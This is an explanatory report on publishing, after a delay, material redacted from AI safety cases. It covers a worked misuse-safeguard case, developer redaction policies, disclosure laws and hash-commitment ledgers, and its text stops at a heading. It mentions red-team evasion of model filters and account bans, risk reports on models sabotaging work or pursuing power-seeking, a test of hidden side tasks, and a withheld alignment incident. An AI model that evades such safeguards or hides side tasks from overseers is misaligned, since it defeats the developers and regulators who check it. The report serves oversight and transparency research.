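# Delayed Release of Withheld Material from AI Safety Cases

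## AI safety cases and the misuse details they leave out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have started to adopt them. An AI developer's case often rests on tests of how well a model resists people who want to use it for harm, and some of the test results would help those people. Developers therefore redact passages from the public version and keep them in the full one. Delayed release means publishing the redacted passages once the reason for withholding them no longer applies.

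Delayed release has precedents. Security researchers withhold details of a software flaw while the vendor fixes it, and governments declassify files after a number of years. Whether delayed release suits AI depends on what the withheld passages contain, which depends on how developers build a safety case.

### From reactors to AI models

According to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. In *Safety cases*, a guide its inspectors use today, the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks operators for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. For example, an operator might claim that the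 fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation. The evidence is calculations, experiments and operating records, and the argument explains why they are enough to support the claim.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains why safety cases spread. Firms in industries such as energy and transport used to assure safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case requires the firm to do that work and show that the outcome is acceptable, using whatever methods suit the system.

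Their paper is also an early full account of how the method could apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors had proposed safety cases for advanced AI some months before. The paper divides a case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". One sample objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments connect the objective to the evidence, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

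Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method behind it. Aerospace engineers develop a safety case alongside the aircraft from the first design onwards, and their engineering decisions provide much of the argument. The AI cases that Feakins and colleagues reviewed mostly start when the model is finished and rely on tests of what it does. If they are right, removing test results from the published version weakens an AI case more, because more of its argument depends on them.

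### Why publication can weaken a safeguard

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributed the fire to fuel that leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe, a technical failure with no enemy involved. The aircraft had a safety case, and ONR's guide still has an appendix on its shortcomings. Publishing that safety case would not have made a leak more likely, and a reader might have noticed the exposed pipe.

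Misuse is different because attackers can read the safety case. A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users getting harmful help from a model, such as a filter, an account ban or an access check. How well it works depends partly on what attackers don't know about it. ONR expects whoever writes a safety case to clearly identify the potential weaknesses in the design and in the case itself. Engineers can use such a list to decide what to repair next in a reactor, but in a misuse case an attacker could also use it to decide where to begin.

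Nuclear plants also face adversaries, and the industry covers them in documents separate from the safety case. Under ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), the company behind a new reactor design writes both a safety case and a security case, which covers theft and sabotage. It must open the relevant parts of both to public comment, except for security-sensitive and commercially confidential information. The companies behind the UK HPR1000, a Chinese-designed reactor, did this on a public website. UK HPR1000's *The GDA process* lists what they withheld: sensitive nuclear information, export-controlled information and commercial secrets.

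An AI misuse case is called a safety case, but its subject is security. The exemption that removes some material from a reactor's safety case would remove much of a misuse case's evidence for its conclusion.

### A worked example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could give a novice real help along one route to large-scale harm, so the developer has to argue that the safeguards hold, not that the model lacks the ability. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, input and output filters, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report evasions, and daily patching.

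The developer begins with a set of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write them to cover the stages of causing harm, in roughly the proportions a malicious user would need.

The developer then pays a red team to try to break the safeguards and get the requests answered. The developer grades each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion. Testers may take the requests in any order and use any resource that a novice could find or buy. Both allowances make the safeguards look weaker than they probably are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

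Account bans complicate the measurement because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time probing the filters. So in the main test, the developer leaves accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate team estimates the right penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team cannot try. The developer then merges the adjusted curves and extrapolates from them to estimate E(r), the time a user needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

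The next step turns time into risk. Clymer and colleagues call it an uplift model, uplift being the extra harm that the assistant makes possible. For any given situation, the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. Uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

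The safeguards enter the calculation through p(t). A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests of an unguarded model. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The risk model gives the novice the same chance of success, but at the later date. In an invented example, 100 requests at 5 a day take 20 days. If evasion adds 40 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 20 with an unguarded model. Many novices will have quit by then, which lowers the estimated risk.

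The developer launches only if the estimate is below a threshold, T. The red team keeps working after launch, and the developer commits to correcting the deployment within a month if the risk is heading above T. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold.

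All of this supports the final claim that the assistant does not increase the risk of the harms in question above T. The claim holds if the assistant could push risk that high only through the route under study, the safeguards and procedures keep the risk from that route below T, and the developer keeps the safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also leave open what to do about harms that unfold too fast for a one-month response.

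### Which parts would help an attacker

*Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in AI reasoning models, contains a redaction rule that transfers well. Its authors cut procedural details, materials, bypass steps and evasion strategies. They keep the identity of the model, the type of failure and enough context for a reader to understand what went wrong. Applied to the example case, the rule sorts the parts roughly like this:

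| Part of the case | Use to an attacker | Use to an outsider judging the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with answers | High | Shows whether the test covered the real threat |
| Red team's methods and transcripts | High while the same safeguards run | Shows whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Findings on evading bans | High while the same checks run | Supports the time penalty |
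| Time-to-evade curves | Low: they give the effort, without the method | The main measurement |
| Uplift model and its inputs | Low | Shows how time became risk |
| Final claims and response policies | Very low | Shows what the developer concluded and promised |

The sorting isn't perfect. A curve showing that the safeguards failed within an hour would contain no method, but it would still show attackers that the system is an easy target.

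A subtler problem is that publishing the red team's methods while the same safeguards are still running would make the safety case less accurate. Clymer and colleagues require testers to know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice attacker will. After publication, novices would start with knowledge that the testers had to work for, so E(r) would overstate the effort novices need.

Withholding details also reduces how confident a reader can be in a safety case, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to estimate by how much. The paper examines a small fragment of a different case, one arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, a reader needs 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, assuming that the components are independent and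 that the claim needs all of them. On the same assumptions, if the reader has to take one component on trust and is only 80% confident in it, confidence in the overall claim falls from 95% to about 77%.

Developers can reduce the conflict by limiting who sees sensitive details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive information that is not core to the results, restricting high-risk reports to outside evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. Buhl and colleagues likewise recommend giving full safety cases to governments and "potentially redacted" ones to outside researchers and the public. These measures help the evaluators and officials who get access, but everyone else still has an incomplete document. Delayed release is a proposal to give them the missing material later.

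### Three withheld items

In a fictional scenario, a developer launches a chat assistant with enough knowledge of biology to worry the developer's own staff. The developer publishes a safety case much like the example above and withholds three documents.

Item A is a test report on how the red team evaded the assistant's filter. It is dangerous on launch day because anyone who follows it can evade the filter the same way. Once the developer replaces the filter, the report stops being dangerous, provided the old methods fail against the new one.

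Item B is the set of hazardous biology questions that the testers used, with the answers. A new filter doesn't make the biology obsolete, so Item B may stay dangerous for years. Clymer and colleagues worry about showing such requests even to a red team, and suggest that a developer could use a milder set if it can justify the substitution. They would also hide the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody tunes a filter to the test. Publication would reveal the questions to those staff, which is a reason for secrecy separate from the risk of helping attackers.

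Item C is the memo explaining why deployment was approved. It names the executives who signed, records the doubts that staff raised, and mentions a competitor's launch date. An attacker would learn almost nothing from it. The memo is mostly embarrassing, and parts are commercially sensitive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to share information publicly while minimising "information hazards" and protecting "commercially sensitive information". Of these two reasons for withholding material, only commercial sensitivity applies to much of Item C. Yet Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could later use safety cases to decide whether a developer was negligent, and the memo may be the most useful of the three documents for that purpose.

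A release trigger is the date or event that ends the reason for withholding an item. Under a safeguard trigger, the developer publishes an item after changing the safeguard that the item would help people evade. Under a capability trigger, the developer publishes once the dangerous help the item would give has become widely available elsewhere. Under a time trigger, the developer publishes after a fixed period. Item A fits the safeguard trigger and Item B fits the capability trigger. No technical event would end the reason for withholding Item C, so only the time trigger fits it.

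## What developers withhold today and how long they must keep it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set out its rules on redaction in more detail than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The rules are part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which describes the catastrophic risks of its models and explains why it continues to deploy them. A risk report covers more than a safety case for a single deployment, but the two use similar evidence, which is similarly difficult to publish.

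### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact parts of a risk report to comply with the law or a contract, to protect intellectual property, to keep information from people who could use it to cause harm, or to protect someone's privacy. The list is open-ended, since the policy introduces it with "include but are not limited to". Anthropic also says it will aim to minimise redactions.

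In the running example, Items A and B would fall under the public safety ground. Item C, the approval memo, would probably count as intellectual property, which the policy extends to "other confidential business information". Anthropic used to describe its commercial redactions more narrowly. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it cut commercially sensitive text where the public benefit didn't justify revealing it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same wording. The policy's list of grounds has no such test, but external reviewers have to answer a similar question, whether the redactions balance Anthropic's interests against the public's.

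Version 3.4 added a duty to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each one, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". Anthropic says it was already doing this before the rule. Delayed release depends on some such duty, because people can't request a passage unless they know it was withheld.

The same version reduced the number of employees guaranteed the full text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 of them. Anthropic promises the rest a minimally redacted report. It says some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company. The 200 are meant to be a check on the public report, since they can object if it misleads. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop employees raising safety concerns in public, but outsiders benefit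 from this check only if one of the 200 speaks up.

External review is a stronger check, but Anthropic must commission a full review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

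A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Roughly, that means the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither test has much to do with misuse. Anthropic could redact most of its evidence on biological weapons without being required to get a full external review, if its models fell short of the research threshold. The Trust can request a review regardless.

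The threshold is also disputed. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's opinion doesn't trigger the duty, because the policy makes Anthropic's own conclusion decisive.

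When a full review takes place, the reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They describe the general nature of the redactions and say whether they accept the stated reasons and whether any redaction bears on their disagreements with the report. This gives the public an informed opinion about the missing text without revealing it.

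The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish a redacted passage by any date or after any event, although it sets deadlines for publishing reports, analysing newly deployed models and sending drafts to reviewers. Anthropic must revisit some past decisions in each new report, but old redactions aren't among them. The policy also sets no period for which Anthropic must keep the full text.

### What Anthropic has withheld in practice

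METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, gives the most detailed outside account of Anthropic's redactions. The sabotage report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe. METR read the unredacted version and found that Anthropic had cut five passages from the public one, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the other.

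METR broadly accepted these labels, with two reservations. It considered one of the four intellectual property passages commercially sensitive but found no intellectual property in it, and it would have labelled the public safety passage "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Still, it believed Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

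These proportions probably aren't typical of misuse cases, because a report on sabotage has little reason to describe how users get past a filter, whereas a case like the worked example is full of such material. If they were typical, a safeguard trigger would release at most one redaction in five, and the rest would need a time trigger or some way of telling when a commercial secret had lost its value.

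Counting redactions also misses whatever a developer left out of the report. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its assessment. METR downgraded its concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power from significant to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks. Anthropic also told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human check had found nothing more worrying in those. METR also learned that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems. The model had probably scored lower than reported, but METR became slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments.

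Anthropic's report left all of this out without marking a redaction. METR made some of it public in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it in the report. A release schedule that covered only marked redactions would not have applied to any of it.

Redactions also vary in size. Anthropic cut an entire appendix from the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of the policy. The table of contents lists it only as "[Appendix redacted]", without a title. The next appendix starts on the same page, so the page numbers don't show how long the missing one is. The neighbouring appendices cover protection levels and the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A reader might guess that the missing appendix is also about security, but couldn't tell which of the report's conclusions depend on it.

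The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of about two pages by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. This took 24 minutes. The review found the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but one of its three criticisms was that Anthropic had completely removed an incident the review ranked among the most informative about the alignment of its models. The review said "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

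Anthropic published this criticism and called all three points fair. It said the other two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. The report still omitted the incident.

It is hard to judge how much weight the objection deserves. A company's own model, working for less than half an hour, is hardly an independent auditor, and the review acknowledged the conflict of interest at the start. But the model, unlike outsiders, had seen the incident. The proposed remedy is also close to the redaction rule in *Chain of Risk*, which removes the method but keeps the type of failure and its context. If an abstracted version was possible in August, the public didn't need to wait for a release date to learn the main point.

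The redaction also made the rest of the report harder to judge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet, including an eleven-month gap in its biological filters. He was modestly reassured, provided that the published failures were representative and the redacted ones wouldn't change the picture much, but readers with only the public version can't check either condition.

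Outside reviewers can check some of the withheld material, but Anthropic has had a say over what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and their conclusions did not change during the publication process. METR had better terms for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. Disclosing which findings depended on missing text would be useful in a system of delayed release, because it would identify the redactions most worth revisiting.

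### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the company promised to publish the scope of its testing, its results and its reasons for each major deployment, along with information on safeguards for its more dangerous models. It reserved the right to redact or summarise this material where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Those two grounds accounted for all five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction, but OpenAI's framework includes no such promise, so readers may not be able to tell what a summarised test report left out.

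Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework focuses more on informing governments. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, which may include evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Neither company promises in its framework to publish withheld evidence later.

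### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. After that, they may publish the information, keep it or delete it.

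The Act also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must report every year on serious safety incidents, using only anonymised and aggregated information. These annual reports are the closest the Act comes to later publication, but they wouldn't give an outsider the evidence behind any particular deployment.

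The five-year rule may not cover Anthropic's risk reports. The rule applies to documents a developer publishes to comply with the Act. Anthropic says its policy may meet some regulatory requirements, but that it addresses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. The missing appendix in the February report might therefore fall outside the rule, unless the report is also one of the documents the Act requires.

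New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set a longer period. It required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027 and appears to adopt California's redaction clause, including the flat five years. The change could let developers delete evidence about a model that people are still using.

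In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models, redacted only where national security law requires it. They also keep detailed documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything from these summaries that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to show readers where they removed it.

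Suppose a developer launches a model in January 2027, redacts its safety documents the same day, and withdraws the model in January 2030. Assuming that California's five years run from the date of the redaction, these are the earliest dates on which it could delete the full text:

| Rule | How long the developer must keep the full text | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No period stated | Any time |
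| California's SB 53 | Five years | January 2032 |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | Deployment plus five years | January 2035 |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | Five years, following California | January 2032 |
| EU Code of Practice | Ten years from launch | January 2037 |

Neither these rules nor the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind set an expiry date for redactions. The laws require developers to keep the full text so that officials can ask for it, and they leave publication to the developer.

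Whether the fictional developer must keep the three items depends largely on how it withheld them. If it attached them to a document that SB 53 requires and blacked out the text, it has to keep them for five years. If it never attached them, it has arguably redacted nothing, and California's retention clause doesn't apply. Item C more likely falls in the second group, since few companies would attach an internal approval memo to a public document. The EU Code would do more to preserve Item C, because signatories also keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments, although that record needn't include staff doubts or a competitor's launch date.

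Five years is probably enough for Item A, because the developer is likely to replace its filter well before then. It may be too short for Item B, because the biology questions could still be dangerous when the five years end. The developer would then have a defensible reason to delete them, which is to prevent a leak. Deletion would be legal in California, and outsiders could never check whether the questions had tested the real threat.

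## Proving later that the released text is the original

Requiring a developer to keep the full text for years doesn't help outsiders much if they can't tell whether the released text is the original. The developer usually controls the only complete copy, and could lose it, cut a few embarrassing sentences, or rewrite it more favorably after an accident. External reviewers who had read the original might notice a change if they remembered the wording.

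A hash commitment is a simple cryptographic technique that lets readers check whether a developer changed a withheld text before releasing it. On the day it withholds the text, the developer publishes a short code computed from it. When the text is released, anyone can recompute the code and see whether it matches the published one.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-3-512, a widely used standard, produces 512 bits, which people usually write as 128 letters and digits. Changing one comma in a hundred-page report produces a completely different code. To commit to a text m, the developer follows these steps:

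1. It picks a long random number r, called the salt.
2. It joins the salt to the text and computes c = H(r + m), where H is the hash function and + means placing one after the other.
3. It publishes c and stores r and m privately.
4. On the release date, it publishes r and m.
5. Anyone can compute H(r + m) and check that the result equals c.

The code hides the text because the only known way to work backwards from c is to guess inputs. It also ties the developer to the text, because nobody can find two inputs with the same code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes both effects to preimage resistance, the difficulty of finding an input that produces a given code. But preimage resistance alone doesn't stop a dishonest developer from preparing a frank version and a flattering one together, then adjusting both until their codes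 match. Preventing this requires collision resistance, a stronger property. Finding a match by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit code, or 2^256 for SHA-3-512, which is far beyond any computer.

The released file must match the original byte for byte. If someone saves a memo in a newer word-processor format, the code changes even though the words don't, so the developer should choose a simple format at the start. The developer should also publish the code somewhere it can't change it unnoticed. A code on the developer's own website is weak evidence of when it was published unless an outside archive has a copy.

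The salt matters most for short passages. OpenWallet Foundation Labs, which develops software for digital identity, gives the example of a hidden age between 18 and 100. Without a salt, an attacker can hash all 83 possible ages and see which one matches. Redactions in a safety case are often as easy to guess, since many are a percentage, a date or an executive's name. With a 128-bit salt, the attacker would have to try about 3 × 10^38 salts for each guess. Each passage needs its own salt, because revealing a passage also reveals its salt, which an attacker could then use to guess any other passage that shares it.

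### Revealing one passage at a time

With a single code for the whole document, a reader can't check anything until the developer has released everything. The simplest solution is a separate code for each passage. RFC 9901, a 2025 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), does this for digital credentials, so a person can reveal one fact about themselves and keep the rest as salted hashes. A related IETF draft, *SD-CWT* (2026), defines "redact" as replacing a value with its hash. An AI developer could do the same in a safety case and print each withheld passage's code where the black bar would go.

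A hash tree does the same job with one published code. Suppose a safety case has 64 withheld passages. The developer hashes each one with its own salt, joins the 64 codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 32 codes. It repeats this until one code remains, called the root, and publishes only that.

To reveal passage 20, the developer publishes the passage, its salt and six codes. The reader hashes the passage with its salt and combines the result with the code for passage 19, then with the codes covering passages 17–18, 21–24, 25–32, 1–16 and 33–64, hashing at each step. If the final result equals the root, passage 20 is genuine. The other 63 passages stay secret. Doubling the number of passages adds only one code to the proof.

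A plain list of codes for 64 passages would take up about four kilobytes, so publishing only the root saves little space. A list also lets outsiders count the redactions and see which ones the developer hasn't opened, whereas the root alone doesn't reveal how many passages there are. For most safety cases the list is probably the better choice.

### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

Anthropic already uses hash commitments for software flaws, though not for safety cases. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues reported that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have been irresponsible. They conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published 15 hashes of reports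 and exploits they held and promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

In May Anthropic opened a public ledger, which now uses SHA-3-512. Each code covers a structured document about one flaw. Anthropic (2026) lists the contents, which include:

- the software project and the location of the flaw
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce it
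- severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm
- the time of discovery
- a separate hash of the proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw

The document contains only a hash of the demonstration, so Anthropic can publish the whole report and still keep the attack code secret. An AI developer could likewise publish a red team's findings with only a hash of the transcripts.

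The list of contents doesn't mention a random salt. Leaving one out is probably harmless for a long technical report, since nobody could guess its exact wording, but it would be a serious mistake for a redacted percentage, which someone could guess.

What the public can see depends on the status of the entry:

| Status of the entry | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Not yet reported to the software's maintainers | Hash and commitment date |
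| Reported | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| Disclosure period over | Also the identifier, project, type of flaw and hashed document |
| Withdrawn or duplicate, before the reveal | Hash and commitment date, with the new status |
| Withdrawn after the reveal | Everything already published, with the date of withdrawal and any recorded reason |
| Cleared after the reveal | Hash and identifiers, without the report or the hashed document |

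Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, learns that the flaw was already known, or edits the details. Editing the details creates a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it finds that another of its entries covers the same flaw. Clearing an entry means taking back a published report.

Anthropic never removes a hash, so none of these changes can make an entry disappear. But if it withdraws an entry before the reveal, outsiders can't tell whether the entry was a false alarm or a real flaw that was hidden. A company would gain little from hiding a flaw in somebody else's software but much more from hiding its own approval memo, so a ledger for safety cases should require a public reason for every withdrawal.

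The dates are also weaker evidence than the hashes. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar problem with the reveal dates. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the stated date isn't necessarily when the public could first read the report.

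### Why VulnCheck counts fewer fixes

As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had 7,349 entries in the ledger. It had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew the maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in total, most of them unchecked.

A week later Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, published a much harsher account of the same data, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He put the number of fixes at 217 and called the result "a staggering failure". He wrote that since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes, while duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600.

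KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, compared the two sets of numbers. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck's 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, but 217 is only 0.6% of all candidates, which include some that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix.

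The breakdown of the ledger given by Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, makes it possible to check the totals:

| Ledger status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The ledger's first two rows add up to 5,083, four fewer than Anthropic's headline count of reported flaws. But the ledger and the headline figures differ by 412 on how many flaws have a fix.

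The delay before publication doesn't seem to explain the difference. Anthropic's policy has been to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, and the ledger might not mark a flaw as fixed until then. But Garrity had found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, against 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. If the wait were the only cause, the ledger should have passed 400 by November. Anthropic hadn't replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

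VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because of the duplicates and withdrawals. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and Anthropic says it counts duplicates as real. The unreviewed reports give more cause for doubt, since the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, concluded that 19 of 34 weren't vulnerabilities.

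Hashes can't settle this dispute, because it is about what "fixed" and "real" mean. Garrity could find the mismatch only because Anthropic published a status for each entry. A ledger of withheld safety evidence would also need a status for each entry, and a definition of each status that matches the headline totals.

### Committing to Items A, B and C

On launch day, the fictional developer could publish a numbered entry for each withheld item alongside its safety case, with a title and a hash for every passage.

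For Item A, the report on evading the filter, separate hashes would let the developer publish the testers' general findings early and keep the working methods secret until it replaces the filter. If users started evading the filter a month after launch, the developer couldn't then insert a warning that the original report lacked.

Item B, the biology questions, needs a salt for each question and answer, because a biologist could list likely questions and hash them all. Separate hashes would also make spot checks possible. If there were 64 questions and a quarter were irrelevant to the real threat, a cleared official who picked eight at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one irrelevant question. The developer couldn't swap in better questions before the check, and the public wouldn't see any of the questions.

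Item B may also stay secret for decades, so its hash has to last. AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, neither of which is a hash function. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argues that language models won't break symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions. In a Chinese news report, *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*, 南 (2026) cites an estimate for SHA-256, an older hash function, by an executive at the security firm Tenable that a quantum computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file that matches a given code. If SHA-3 did start to look weak, the developer could hash the same text with a newer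 function and publish the new code while people still trusted the old one.

The developer would be most tempted to rewrite Item C, the approval memo. Parts of it are easy to guess, since only a few executives could have signed it and the competitor's launch date is one of a few hundred days, so those passages need salts too. Even more importantly, the developer should hash the memo on the day the executives sign it, because a hash made after the lawyers have softened the wording would protect only the softened version.

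### What a matching hash leaves unproven

Carlini and colleagues note that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Item A could contain invented test results and still match its hash. A hash also doesn't help anyone judge a claim before the file is released. In June, when Anthropic's hashes were already public, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

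A developer can also leave things out of a document, as METR found with Anthropic's sabotage report, and a hash would not reveal the omission. A developer could commit to several versions of a memo and later release only the most flattering one. Numbered entries with one hash per passage make this harder, as long as the developer can't withdraw the other versions without giving a reason.

A hash also cannot make anyone publish. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings in June that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without a reveal. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The ledger showed that the reveals were late, but only Anthropic could publish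 them. If a developer loses the text or the salt, nobody can open the entry, and outsiders cannot tell the loss from a refusal.

### Escrow and time locks

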